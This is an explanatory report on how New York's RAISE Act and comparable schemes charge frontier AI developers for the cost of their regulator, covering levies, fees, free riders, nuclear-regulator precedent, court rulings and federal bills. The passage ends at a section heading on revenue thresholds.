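# Charging frontier AI developers for their regulator: fees, free riders and who has to pay

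## What it means to charge developers for their regulator

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that took an exceptionally large amount of computation to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and a small number of other firms build such models and sell access to them for uses such as writing, programming and research. Some governments have started to supervise these firms because they worry that a very capable model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or that its developer could lose control of it. Supervision costs money because a regulator has to hire specialists, run secure computer systems, read what the firms submit and sometimes take a firm to court. Taxpayers, the developers or both can pay for it.

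New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, makes the largest AI developers pay what the state spends on administering it. Banks and insurers have long paid for their own supervision this way. The arrangement is new for AI developers, and the state has yet to work out much of it publicly.

### What a regulator of frontier AI does

Much of the regulator's work is receiving reports. Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to notify a state office of a "critical safety incident", such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by the theft of model weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts). The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If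 people are in imminent danger, the developer must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The largest developers also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office must review developers' incident reports, may review reports from the public, and from 2028 must write an annual report for the governor and the legislature.

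A regulator also checks safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they look for catastrophic risks, what they do to reduce them, how they protect the weights of unreleased models and who inside the firm is responsible. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish their frameworks and follow them. A developer that breaches its own framework violates the Act, so the state has to compare the document with what the firm does.

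A third activity is testing the models directly, which a separate body will do in New York. On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, whether users can manipulate them and whether they produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). More than 80 scientists will contribute, with computing power from Empire AI, a partnership between the state and private institutions. The centre can study only what companies disclose publicly, a weakness noted in Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. It has its own funding, which The Paypers (2026), a trade publication on payments, puts at $55 million in donations and capital.

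The state's Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, publishes no framework or makes false statements about risk. The office that receives the reports can impose certain smaller penalties itself after a hearing.

### Levies, service fees, taxes and penalties

A developer might pay the state for several different reasons, and the reason determines how much the state may charge and whom it may charge.

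A levy is a compulsory charge that spreads a regulator's general costs over a group of firms. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and will administer the RAISE Act, already gets most of its funding from levies. A section of the state's Financial Services Law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*, directs the head of the department to charge its operating expenses to the industries it regulates. Insurers based in the state share the costs of insurance regulation proportionally. An insurer owes its share even if it asked the department for nothing that year.

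A service fee pays for work on one firm. For example, a company that wants to deal in virtual currency in New York needs a permit called the BitLicense from the Department of Financial Services. The one-time fee is $5,000, and only firms that apply pay it. In April 2022 the legislature added a levy, so virtual-currency firms now also owe an annual charge for their supervision. Mondaq's *New York's Superintendent Of Financial Services Addresses BitLicense Delays* reported at the time that comparable annual charges for other institutions ran from $15,000 to over $80,000, depending on size and type. Adrienne Harris, then the superintendent, welcomed the new power, saying it would let her build a staff with the necessary expertise. The department had been slow to process applications, and the levy gave it money for hiring that did not depend on how many firms applied.

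A tax raises money for general public purposes. A developer that does business in New York may owe the state's corporate franchise tax, for example, but the legislature can spend the proceeds on schools or roads, and the amount has no connection with any regulator's costs. Under a cost-recovery levy, by contrast, the regulator starts from its spending and sets the charges to raise that sum and no more.

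Developers pay penalties only when they break the law. Under the RAISE Act, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on the severity of the violation. A regulator cannot sensibly plan its budget around penalties, because they would bring in nothing if every developer complied, but the office would still have to pay salaries.

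The word "assessment" can mislead readers of New York's RAISE Act. American statutes often use it for a levy, but the Act uses it for a developer's study of the risks of its models. Both meanings appear in one list in WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local radio station's account of the governor's announcement, which says developers are to "file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks" and "pay assessments". Calling the charge a "levy" avoids the confusion.

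### The obligated set and the free rider

The obligated set is all the firms that the law requires to register and pay, whether or not they do so. In New York, these are the "large frontier developers", meaning those above the RAISE Act's thresholds for training computation and group revenue, that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model wholly or partly in the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that having headquarters elsewhere does not automatically exempt a company. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they are not in the set. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, interprets the law as also leaving out firms that merely use, host or license models from others.

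A free rider is a party that benefits from the regulator's work without paying its share. It can be a non-registrant, meaning a member of the obligated set that breaks the law by failing to register. A free rider can also act lawfully. For example, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold can file an incident report, which the office must review without charge.

### An earlier proposal in California

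California considered making developers pay before New York did. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Early versions would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to send the division certificates of compliance, and it could have charged them fees, including one for submitting a certificate, to cover its reasonable costs and no more. The scheme mixed a levy with a service fee, because the charge for a particular filing would have covered part of the cost of a general regulator.

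Industry critics objected to the bill, and in a July 2024 letter Anthropic asked for changes that included removing the division. In August, as the bill passed through the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Wiener accepted amendments that deleted the division and gave some of its functions to a board within an existing agency. He presented them as a response to concerns from Anthropic and others in the industry. The dispute was over whether California needed a new regulator with broad powers. The fee appears to have been dropped because the division it was meant to fund had been deleted, not because anyone had won an argument about who should pay. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024.

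California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the following year, and New York later borrowed its main definitions for the RAISE Act. The RAISE Act's charge on developers has no counterpart in SB 53. Its wording comes from New York law, where the phrase about operating expenses, "including all direct and indirect costs", appears almost word for word in the provision under which the Department of Financial Services bills insurers.

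### Section 1428 of the RAISE Act

The New York legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and signed it on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The amendment repealed and replaced the earlier text, and section 1428 of the new text contains the levy.

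Section 1428 opens by prohibiting large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, in whole or in part, unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and are "paying the required share". Payment is a condition of doing business as well as a debt, so a developer that has filed all its papers but not paid is in breach. But the section creates no licence that the state could revoke, and its own sanctions are all monetary.

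The disclosure statement is how a firm registers. It has to give:

- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- its principal address and the address of each office in New York;
- for a privately held firm, everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, and everyone who did so in the previous five years;
- for a publicly traded firm, everyone who owns 50 per cent or more;
- three contacts, the first of whom must answer the state's inquiries.

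The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. The list does not include revenue, training computation or number of users, and the state would need at least one such figure to divide a bill by anything other than the number of firms. The office could ask for these figures, because the section also lets it prescribe the form and request any further information it requires.

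Under the Act, the department charges large frontier developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the operating expenses, both direct and indirect, "of administering the obligations imposed by this article". The salary of an official who reads incident reports would be a direct cost, and that official's share of the costs of the building and the payroll department would be an indirect one. Those obligations are all the ones in the Act, including those on smaller developers, so the large developers also pay for the office's dealings with the smaller ones.

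A developer can be sanctioned under the section for operating without a current disclosure statement, giving false information in it, or failing to pay on time. After notice and a hearing, the office may impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day the firm fails to file or to correct false information. This daily penalty does not apply to a firm that has filed a truthful statement but pays late. The office may also charge "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Both sanctions are in addition to any other penalty under the Act.

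Finally, the office must publish a list of the large developers that have filed. The list will not identify developers that should have filed but didn't, and the section does not require it to show who has paid.

### What the text leaves open

The words "pro rata" mean "in proportion", and a proportion needs something to be in proportion to. In general, a levy of this type follows a simple formula:

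firm's bill = cost base × (firm's quantity ÷ total of that quantity across all paying firms)

The cost base is the part of the regulator's spending the charges are meant to recover, and the charging base is the quantity used to divide that cost among developers. Section 1428 describes the cost base in general terms but doesn't specify a charging base. Firms' pro rata shares depend on which charging base the department uses. Suppose the office costs $10 million and two firms must pay, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $9 billion. If the department counts firms, each pays $5 million. If it uses revenue, the smaller firm pays $1 million and the larger $9 million. If it uses training computation, and the smaller firm used three-fifths of the total that year, the smaller firm pays $6 million.

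The section also sets no cap on a single firm's bill or on the total. The only limit is that the department may recover no more than the expenses of administering the Act, so if those expenses double, the bills can too. The statute contains no figure from which developers could estimate what they might owe, and no date on which the first payment is due.

The phrase "amount equal to the assessments owed" is harder to interpret. It could mean the debt itself, so that a firm that had failed to pay a $1 million share would face an order for $1 million, plus any daily penalties for not filing. It could also mean a further sum of the same size, in which case the firm would owe $2 million.

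DWT takes the first view and describes the provision as "recovery of unpaid assessments". The drafting gives that view some support, because the section allows the office to levy "civil penalties, fees, and costs" and calls only the $1,000 a day a civil penalty, not the other amount. Courts also tend to read penalties narrowly when a text is unclear. But there are arguments for the second view too. The sanctions apply in addition to "any other penalty or liability" under the Act, and the unpaid share is already a liability under the Act. A drafter who wanted the office only to collect the debt could have written "the assessments owed" without "an amount equal to". And if the amount is only the debt, a registered firm that pays late faces no extra cost under this section, not even interest. The first reading seems more likely, but not by enough for a finance director to rely on it.

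It is even less clear what a non-registrant owes. A firm's share does not exist until the department assesses it, and the department may never have assessed a firm it did not know about. The sanctions apply to a person who operates a "large frontier model", which is probably a drafting error, because the Act does not define that term, although it defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer".

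The office has the power to settle most of these points, since section 1429 authorises it to adopt whatever rules it needs to carry out the Act. The department has also been through this before. When the legislature approved the levy on virtual-currency firms in 2022, nobody had yet announced the amounts, and the method came afterwards in a regulation. As CryptoSlate's *Crypto Law Profile* describes it, that regulation adds together two components:

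- a supervisory component, which depends on the value of the currency a firm holds for customers and on the number of its New York transactions, with firms sorted on each measure into small, medium and large;
- a regulatory component, which reflects the basic cost of examining a firm.

The department sends estimated quarterly bills during a fiscal year that runs from 1 April to 31 March, then a final bill that corrects the estimates. It could use the same calendar for AI developers without much difficulty. It could not use the same measures, because frontier developers hold no customer currency. Size classes are only roughly proportional, so if the department wanted them for AI developers too, it would have to satisfy itself that "pro rata" permits them.

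### Where New York stood in late 2026

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and sits within the Department of Financial Services. Hochul proposed it in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, and the industry association Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed it the same day as a "forward-thinking move". Spangler (2026) reported on 21 September that DIGIT had its first full-time employee, whom WRFA identifies as Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and the governor's office promised more full-time staff in the following weeks and months.

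The only budget figure in circulation is $10.4 million, from Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. This Ukrainian news report says the state budget includes that sum for computer systems and a compliance team, and that the administration had not said how large the office would eventually be. Because the figure comes from a foreign news report, it needs confirmation from a state document. It is also unclear how much of the money is for setting up the office and how much will recur each year. The appropriation doesn't settle who pays in the end, since the state can spend the money first and recover it from developers later.

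The figure still gives a sense of scale. If the state recovered all of it from eight firms in equal shares, each would pay $1.3 million. That is about a quarter of one per cent of revenue for a firm at the Act's threshold of $500 million, and a far smaller fraction for the biggest developers. Eight is only an illustration, as the state has not published how many firms it expects to pay.

Registration began on 10 November 2026, when the state opened an online portal. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it before 1 January. The state can act against firms that don't register, but a spokesperson declined to explain how, as The Paypers also reported. On 17 November, the Attorney General announced a dedicated unit for enforcing AI law. The state's law could also face a legal challenge, because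 the federal government has said it intends to contest state AI laws that it considers burdensome.

The levy has moved more slowly than the rest. The National Law Review's compliance guide, which runs to late November, gives the department's deadlines for registration (1 January) and for risk summaries (within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter). On the levy, it says only that payments "also require attention", and gives no formula, amount or due date. By then the department does not appear to have sent a first bill or published a rule for dividing the cost, so the largest developers must register before they can work out what registration will cost them.

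## Deciding which of the regulator's costs developers should pay

New York's levy recovers what the state spends administering the RAISE Act. A levy could also cover other costs, because a regulator of frontier AI may test models, pay for research and advise ministers. The case for billing developers is much stronger for some of this work than for the rest.

### Who causes each cost and who benefits

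The cost of supervising a particular developer is the easiest to trace. Officials read its safety framework and question its staff only because it trained a frontier model. The public benefits from this supervision, and so does the developer, since business customers or insurers may trust it more if it is supervised.

A regulator that tests a single model can work out the cost by recording the hours it spends. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models much as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, suggests how much such work there could be. A developer would need the regulator's authorisation before training a large model. The regulator would monitor the training, and during it the two would agree on requirements and on experiments to show that the model meets each one. The regulator would then verify the results and set conditions for release. Nearly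 all of this work would be for one applicant. A test that a regulator runs on its own initiative is less obviously a service, because the developer didn't ask for it, but the developer's model still causes the expense.

By contrast, no single firm causes the regulator's general evaluation research. If the regulator develops and publishes a better way to measure whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, every developer can use it, and so can universities, foreign governments and companies choosing which model to buy.

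The cost of incident analysis can be partly traced to individual developers. One developer's model causes an incident, but the lessons help everyone who builds or uses similar models. Billing the reporting firm by the hour would also be unwise, because a developer that knows it will be charged for reporting might decide that an ambiguous event doesn't count as an incident.

When the regulator pursues an unregistered firm, that firm causes the cost but cannot be billed until someone finds it. Registered firms benefit modestly, because their shares of the bill fall when another firm pays and a rival can no longer save money by ignoring the law. Advice to government has the weakest link to developers. If the governor's staff want a briefing on AI and cyberattacks, they cause the cost, and they and the public benefit.

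### The arguments for charging and for taxation

The simplest reason to charge developers is that they create the risk. The state would not need the regulator without them, and they earn the profits from the models it supervises. But under a cost-recovery levy, a firm's share of a $20 million office has no relation to the damage its model might do. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, separate three purposes that a charge on AI can serve: discouraging harmful activity, redistributing gains and losses, and funding regulatory capacity. A cost-recovery levy serves only the last. A legislature that wanted to discourage dangerous training runs would need a different and probably much larger charge.

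Supporters also expect industry funding to grow with the industry. Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the sector would give oversight a steady source of revenue, at a time when governments struggle to compete with private firms for technical staff. Funding from a tax set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the industry, but funding from cost recovery might not, because the total follows the regulator's spending. If the legislature keeps the office at ten people while developers' revenue triples, the levy stays the same.

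Charging developers spares taxpayers only part of the regulator's cost. In the United States, a regulatory charge is normally a deductible business expense. At the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, a $1 million levy can therefore reduce a profitable developer's federal tax by up to $210,000, which other taxpayers eventually make up. Developers may also raise their prices, so that customers pay part of the levy.

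The case for paying from general taxation is strongest for research. A state that charges eight developers for research that helps the whole world makes them pay for other people's benefits, including those of competitors outside its jurisdiction. However, developers are among the heaviest users of evaluation methods, and a regulator can't supervise them competently without research. This justifies charging them for studies the regulator needs for its inspections, but gives little reason to charge them for an open-ended research programme.

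A legislature can bill the industry for the regulator and still vote on the regulator's budget each year, by approving the spending first and having the regulator recover it afterwards. Some people prefer taxation because that annual vote keeps the regulator answerable to elected representatives, but fees approved this way do the same. The legislature loses control only if it lets the regulator spend fee income without its approval. Annual votes also have a drawback, because a legislature can underfund a regulator it dislikes or fail to pass a budget on time.

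### Official rules on cost recovery

Several governments have general rules for deciding which costs to recover through charges. The US Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-25, *User Charges* (revised in 1993), tells federal agencies to charge identifiable recipients for special benefits from a federal activity beyond those the general public receives. Its examples include a licence to carry on a business and a service that adds to public confidence in the recipient's business. The charge should normally cover the government's full cost, including overheads. An agency should not charge when the beneficiary is hard to identify and the service mainly benefits the general public.

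The circular also lets an agency charge the full cost of a service to its recipient when the public benefits only incidentally. A federal agency that tested a model before licensing it could therefore charge the developer the whole cost, even though the testing would also make the public safer. It could not do the same for general evaluation research, because the public's benefit from that work is more than incidental. The circular gives way to any conflicting statute, and it doesn't bind New York.

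*Managing Public Money*, the UK Treasury's handbook on public spending, also starts from full cost, including overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital, so that the state neither profits from the people it charges nor leaves taxpayers to subsidise them. Public bodies need legal authority to charge. The handbook cautions against cross-subsidy, where one group pays more than its own service costs so that another can pay less, and normally treats such charges as a form of tax. New York's arrangement includes a cross-subsidy, since large developers pay for the office's dealings with smaller ones.

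Australia's cost recovery policy also separates fees for individual firms from levies on groups. The law treats a levy as a tax, and the constitution requires a separate Act to impose it. Before charging, a government body publishes a statement of its activities, their costs and the charges. The charges ordinarily don't cover the cost of policy development or of services to ministers and parliament.

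The three sets of rules agree that a firm should pay the full cost of work done on it alone, and that taxes should fund work whose beneficiaries nobody can identify. Disputes arise over work that benefits an industry as a whole. The US nuclear power regulator has dealt with such disputes for four decades.

### How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors and many other uses of radioactive material in the United States. Its annual budget in recent years has been a little over $900 million, and fees have covered more than four-fifths of it.

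A firm pays an hourly fee when NRC staff work on its application, licence amendment or inspection. The standard rate for fiscal year 2025 was $318. The NRC sets the rate by adding up the pay of the staff who do this work, the cost of supporting them and a share of the agency's overheads, then dividing the total by the hours it expects those staff to spend on the work. At the 2025 rate, a 2,000-hour review costs the applicant $636,000.

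The annual fee covers work that serves a class of licensees together, such as writing rules and much of the agency's safety research. For power reactors the calculation is:

annual fee per reactor = (budget for the class − hourly fees expected from the class) ÷ number of licensed reactors

If the class budget is $650 million and the agency expects to collect $150 million in hourly fees, both round figures of roughly the right size, $500 million remains. Split among 94 reactors, that is about $5.3 million each. Subtracting the expected hourly fees before dividing the rest prevents double charging.

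Congress has several times changed how much of the NRC's budget should be recovered through fees. A 1985 statute allowed annual charges for up to a third of the agency's costs, and a 1990 statute raised total fee recovery to about 100 per cent. Licensees complained that they were paying for work that did not benefit them, so Congress lowered the target in steps to 90 per cent by 2005. This was a crude remedy because the excluded 10 per cent did not correspond to any particular list of activities. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 replaced it with a requirement that, from fiscal year 2021, the NRC recover approximately all of its budget after removing specified activities.

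Congress named some of these activities itself, including general homeland security work, support for universities and the preparation of rules for advanced reactors. It let the commission identify others, and recent NRC fee rules have taken out:

- international activities;
- oversight of the states that regulate radioactive material themselves;
- the cost of reduced fees for small firms and of exemptions for non-profit educational institutions;
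- costs connected with unregistered general licensees, which are holders of certain radioactive devices who have not registered with the agency.

The last item resembles the problem of the unregistered AI developer, and the NRC has taxpayers cover it. However, the NRC charges reactor operators for much of its reactor research. The nuclear precedent therefore supports charging AI developers for research tied to their supervision, but not for all the research a government might want on AI.

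The 2019 Act also limits a reactor's annual fee to its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation, so the agency can't pass on every increase in its spending. Congress still approves the NRC's budget every year, and the fees offset it. A 2024 law deliberately subsidizes new entrants by giving applicants for advanced reactors a lower hourly rate, initially $148, which leaves out most overheads.

An AI regulator could copy the NRC's two-part structure, charging hourly fees for testing individual models and an annual levy for work common to all developers. The main difference is the number of payers. The NRC spreads a change in its costs over more than ninety reactors, whereas each of eight AI developers would bear an eighth of it under an equal split. The NRC also has a licence file for every reactor, while an AI regulator has to work out who its payers are.

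### When a fee is a tax

A legislature can tax anyone for almost any public purpose, but an agency can charge only what a statute allows. US courts have struck down agency fees that looked like taxes and that Congress had not clearly authorized.

In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court considered an annual charge of 30 cents per subscriber that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on cable television operators under a 1952 statute that lets federal agencies charge for services. The Court held that the statute allowed charges measured by the value to the recipient. Much of the commission's work protected the public, and making operators pay for that too would have come close to letting an agency levy taxes. The Court described a fee as a charge connected to a voluntary act, such as applying for a licence. On the same day, it rejected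 annual charges that the Federal Power Commission had spread over electricity and gas companies, because the statute covered specific services to specific recipients, not the cost of regulating whole industries.

Those decisions seemed to threaten every industry levy, but *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) removed most of the threat. Congress had told the Secretary of Transportation to fund pipeline safety through fees on pipeline operators. It specified who had to pay, listed a few bases for dividing the bill (such as pipeline miles, volume and revenue), restricted the money to pipeline safety and capped the total at 105 per cent of its appropriation for that work. A pipeline company argued that this gave the Secretary the power to tax. The Court unanimously upheld the scheme and said that calling the charge a fee or a tax made no constitutional difference. Congress may let an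 agency set either kind of charge if it gives the agency adequate guidance, but it must clearly state its intention if the agency is to recover the cost of work that does not directly benefit the payers.

A legislature drafting an AI levy should therefore name the payers, say expressly that they will pay for work that benefits the public, list the permitted charging bases and set a ceiling, rather than rely on a general power to charge for services. Section 1428 names the payers but does not list the permitted charging bases or set a ceiling.

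The two decisions concern Congress and federal agencies, but New York has its own law on the subject. The state constitution requires a law that delegates the taxing power to specify the types of taxes and provide for their review. If a New York court held that the AI levy was a tax, the missing charging base would be a more serious defect than it is for a regulatory fee. The classification can also determine where a developer may sue, because the federal Tax Injunction Act generally stops federal courts from blocking the collection of state taxes. Courts applying that Act tend to ask whether the money goes to general public purposes or pays for regulating the payers. Under that test, a levy limited to the cost of administering the RAISE Act looks more like a regulatory fee, but it would look less like one if it also funded general research.

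### What existing AI bodies cost

Taxpayers fund the main public bodies that evaluate frontier models, and the budgets of those bodies indicate roughly how much developers might have to pay. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models and does research but does not regulate, said in 2025 that its funding was £66 million a year (nearly $90 million). In the United States, Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024 for the body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, started with a reported €46.5 million moved from existing programmes. These bodies do different work, and the European figure was start-up money, so the amounts give only an order of magnitude. The $10.4 million reported for New York's office is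 at the low end, which makes sense because the office reads reports and doesn't test models.

The AI Act of 2024 gives the Commission no power to charge a levy for the AI Office's supervision. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only as a penalty. The Digital Services Act, a similar EU law passed two years earlier, does include a levy. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay an annual supervisory fee, capped at 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged their first bills, and in September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions behind them because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong type of legal act. The court let the charges stand temporarily while the Commission corrected this.

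In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Omnibus that amended the AI Act in 2026. The proposal would have let the Commission charge providers that apply to it for a pre-market assessment of certain high-risk AI systems. Even if the adopted law keeps that clause, the charge is a service fee for a narrow group of applicants, and the EU budget would still pay for supervising general-purpose models.

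### How two federal bills would fund oversight

US representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal system in June 2026. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would give CAISI a statutory basis and authorise Congress to appropriate $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. CAISI's director could also charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers and to the independent organisations that would audit them. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office calls this "additional fee authority", which suggests that the sponsors meant to fund CAISI from both taxes and fees.

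The draft would let the director recover a very wide range of costs, covering the entire section that establishes CAISI as well as the transparency and audit rules. CAISI's duties include evaluating foreign competitors' AI systems, advising the president, helping agencies to fight fraud and listing occupations that need more training. Developers do not cause most of this work, and under the NRC's rules, taxpayers would pay for much of it. The draft caps the fees at the costs and requires the director to set them by formal rule after public comment, but it doesn't specify whether the director must first subtract the $100 million appropriation. If CAISI recovered $100 million from eight firms in equal shares, each would pay $12.5 million, or 2.5 per cent of revenue for a firm at the draft's $500 million threshold.

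The fees would go into a separate fund that CAISI could spend without further appropriation, so Congress would have less control over CAISI than over the NRC. The section that creates CAISI and its fees would expire three years after enactment.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the larger draft. Its registration clause closely follows New York's, down to the ownership percentages and the three contacts. But New York recovers the cost of administering the obligations in the whole article, while the federal fee would cover only the cost of administering "this subsection", meaning registration. Taxpayers would pay to review incident reports, license auditors and prepare emergency orders against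 dangerous models. The bill authorises no money for this work and doesn't let the Commerce Department keep the fees. Under general federal law, an agency must pay such receipts into the Treasury unless a statute says otherwise.

Developers would still pay for much of their oversight under the FRONTIER Act, though not through the government. Large developers would have to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with their own safety frameworks, and the biggest would also have to retain a licensed organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate. These costs don't appear in a regulator's budget, so comparing fees alone would make the federal scheme look cheaper for developers than it is.

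Either measure could affect New York's levy. The June draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, concludes that this could displace the frontier laws of New York, California and Illinois. But the draft would leave alone state laws on what happens at or after deployment, and the levy in section 1428 applies to firms that develop, deploy or operate a model. New York could therefore argue that the levy survived for deployed models. If so, the state would have fewer obligations to administer and lower costs to recover.

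The FRONTIER Act as introduced is a more direct threat. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category expressly includes requirements to obtain "registration" in connection with developing or releasing a model. The bill does not mention state levies, but if it displaced most of the RAISE Act's duties, New York would have little left to administer and almost nothing to charge for. The bill does not define "new", and New York's best reply might be that its obligations don't qualify because they took effect before the federal law.

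The sponsors have since become more willing to preserve state laws. On 19 November Trahan released a summary under which the bill would set a floor and more protective state laws would survive, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. The full text had not appeared by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. That is harder to decide for a levy, which protects people only indirectly, by paying for the officials who protect them. If New York's reporting duties survived as more protective, a court would probably let the state go on funding them, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the bill.

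Neither measure is close to becoming law. The bill will lapse in January 2027 with the current Congress unless it passes first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, with a 56–44 majority in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. Faivre and Cen point out that tax measures can pass by simple majority through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal legislation. Congress used reconciliation acts to create the pipeline fees in 1985 and to raise the NRC's fees in 1990. The procedure suits a levy better than the duties that go with it, because Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The president would still have to sign the bill.

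### An illustrative budget of $20 million

Suppose a regulator does all six kinds of work and spends $20 million a year, with overheads included in each line. The amounts are invented, but the split follows from the reasoning above.

| Activity | Cost | Charge to developers | Leave to taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising named firms | $6.0m | $6.0m (levy) | – |
| Testing individual models | $4.0m | $4.0m (service fees) | – |
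| General evaluation research | $3.5m | – | $3.5m |
| Incident analysis | $3.0m | $2.0m (levy) | $1.0m |
| Pursuing unregistered firms | $1.5m | – | $1.5m |
| Advising government | $2.0m | – | $2.0m |
| Total | $20.0m | $12.0m | $8.0m |

Developers pay $12 million, or 60 per cent of the total. Hourly fees for tests raise $4 million of this, and a levy on the whole group raises the other $8 million. The incident line is based on the assumption that two-thirds of the work concerns reports from large developers, and that the rest concerns smaller firms and the public.

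The most debatable costs are research and the pursuit of unregistered firms. If the regulator needed all of the research for its inspections, the NRC's approach would add $3.5 million to the levy. The regulator could also charge registered firms for the pursuit, since they gain when another firm starts paying. The table assigns pursuit costs to taxpayers because law-abiding firms would otherwise pay more whenever others broke the law. The state can recover some of the money from the firms it catches.

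The same office could recover very different amounts under the three American texts. The June draft would let it charge developers for all $20 million. New York's RAISE Act would probably let it charge for $10.5 million, covering supervision, incident analysis and the pursuit of unregistered firms, because the act doesn't impose model testing, general research or policy advice. Under the FRONTIER Act, the office could recover only what it spent on registration. If that took $500,000 of the supervision budget, taxpayers would pay the other $19.5 million.

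## Deciding which developers must pay

After deciding how much to recover, a legislature has to define which developers must pay, using facts the regulator can check. American laws and bills mostly base the definition on how much computation a developer used in training, the
firm's size and its connection to the jurisdiction. A law could also base it on what the developer's models can do.

### Training computation

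Training computation is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. It is a rough proxy for capability, because models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable. New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (FLOP), counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run it intends to take past the threshold, so it cannot put off its duties by leaving the run unfinished.

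A regulator can check a developer's figure in two ways. The first uses a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the small pieces of text a model processes. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the 10^26 threshold. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their working speed and running time. For example, 50,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second reach 10^26 in 58 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that run costs about $140 million. If the two estimates do not match, the regulator can ask for data-centre logs or cloud invoices.

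The harder problem is deciding what computation to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list several open questions, including whether to count the computation used to generate text for training another model, which is a common practice, and whether to count work repeated when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. These choices matter more than they used to. Training after the main run once took about 1 per cent of total training computation, but by 2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent. A developer near the threshold could choose whichever method keeps its total below it.

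A firm can also stay under the threshold by building a smaller model that performs well. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, which outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. A developer can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million. The final text dropped that rule. A firm that distils its own frontier model gains nothing, since it is already a frontier developer, but one that distils a rival's model could sell a strong product without having to pay.

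### Revenue and spending on AI

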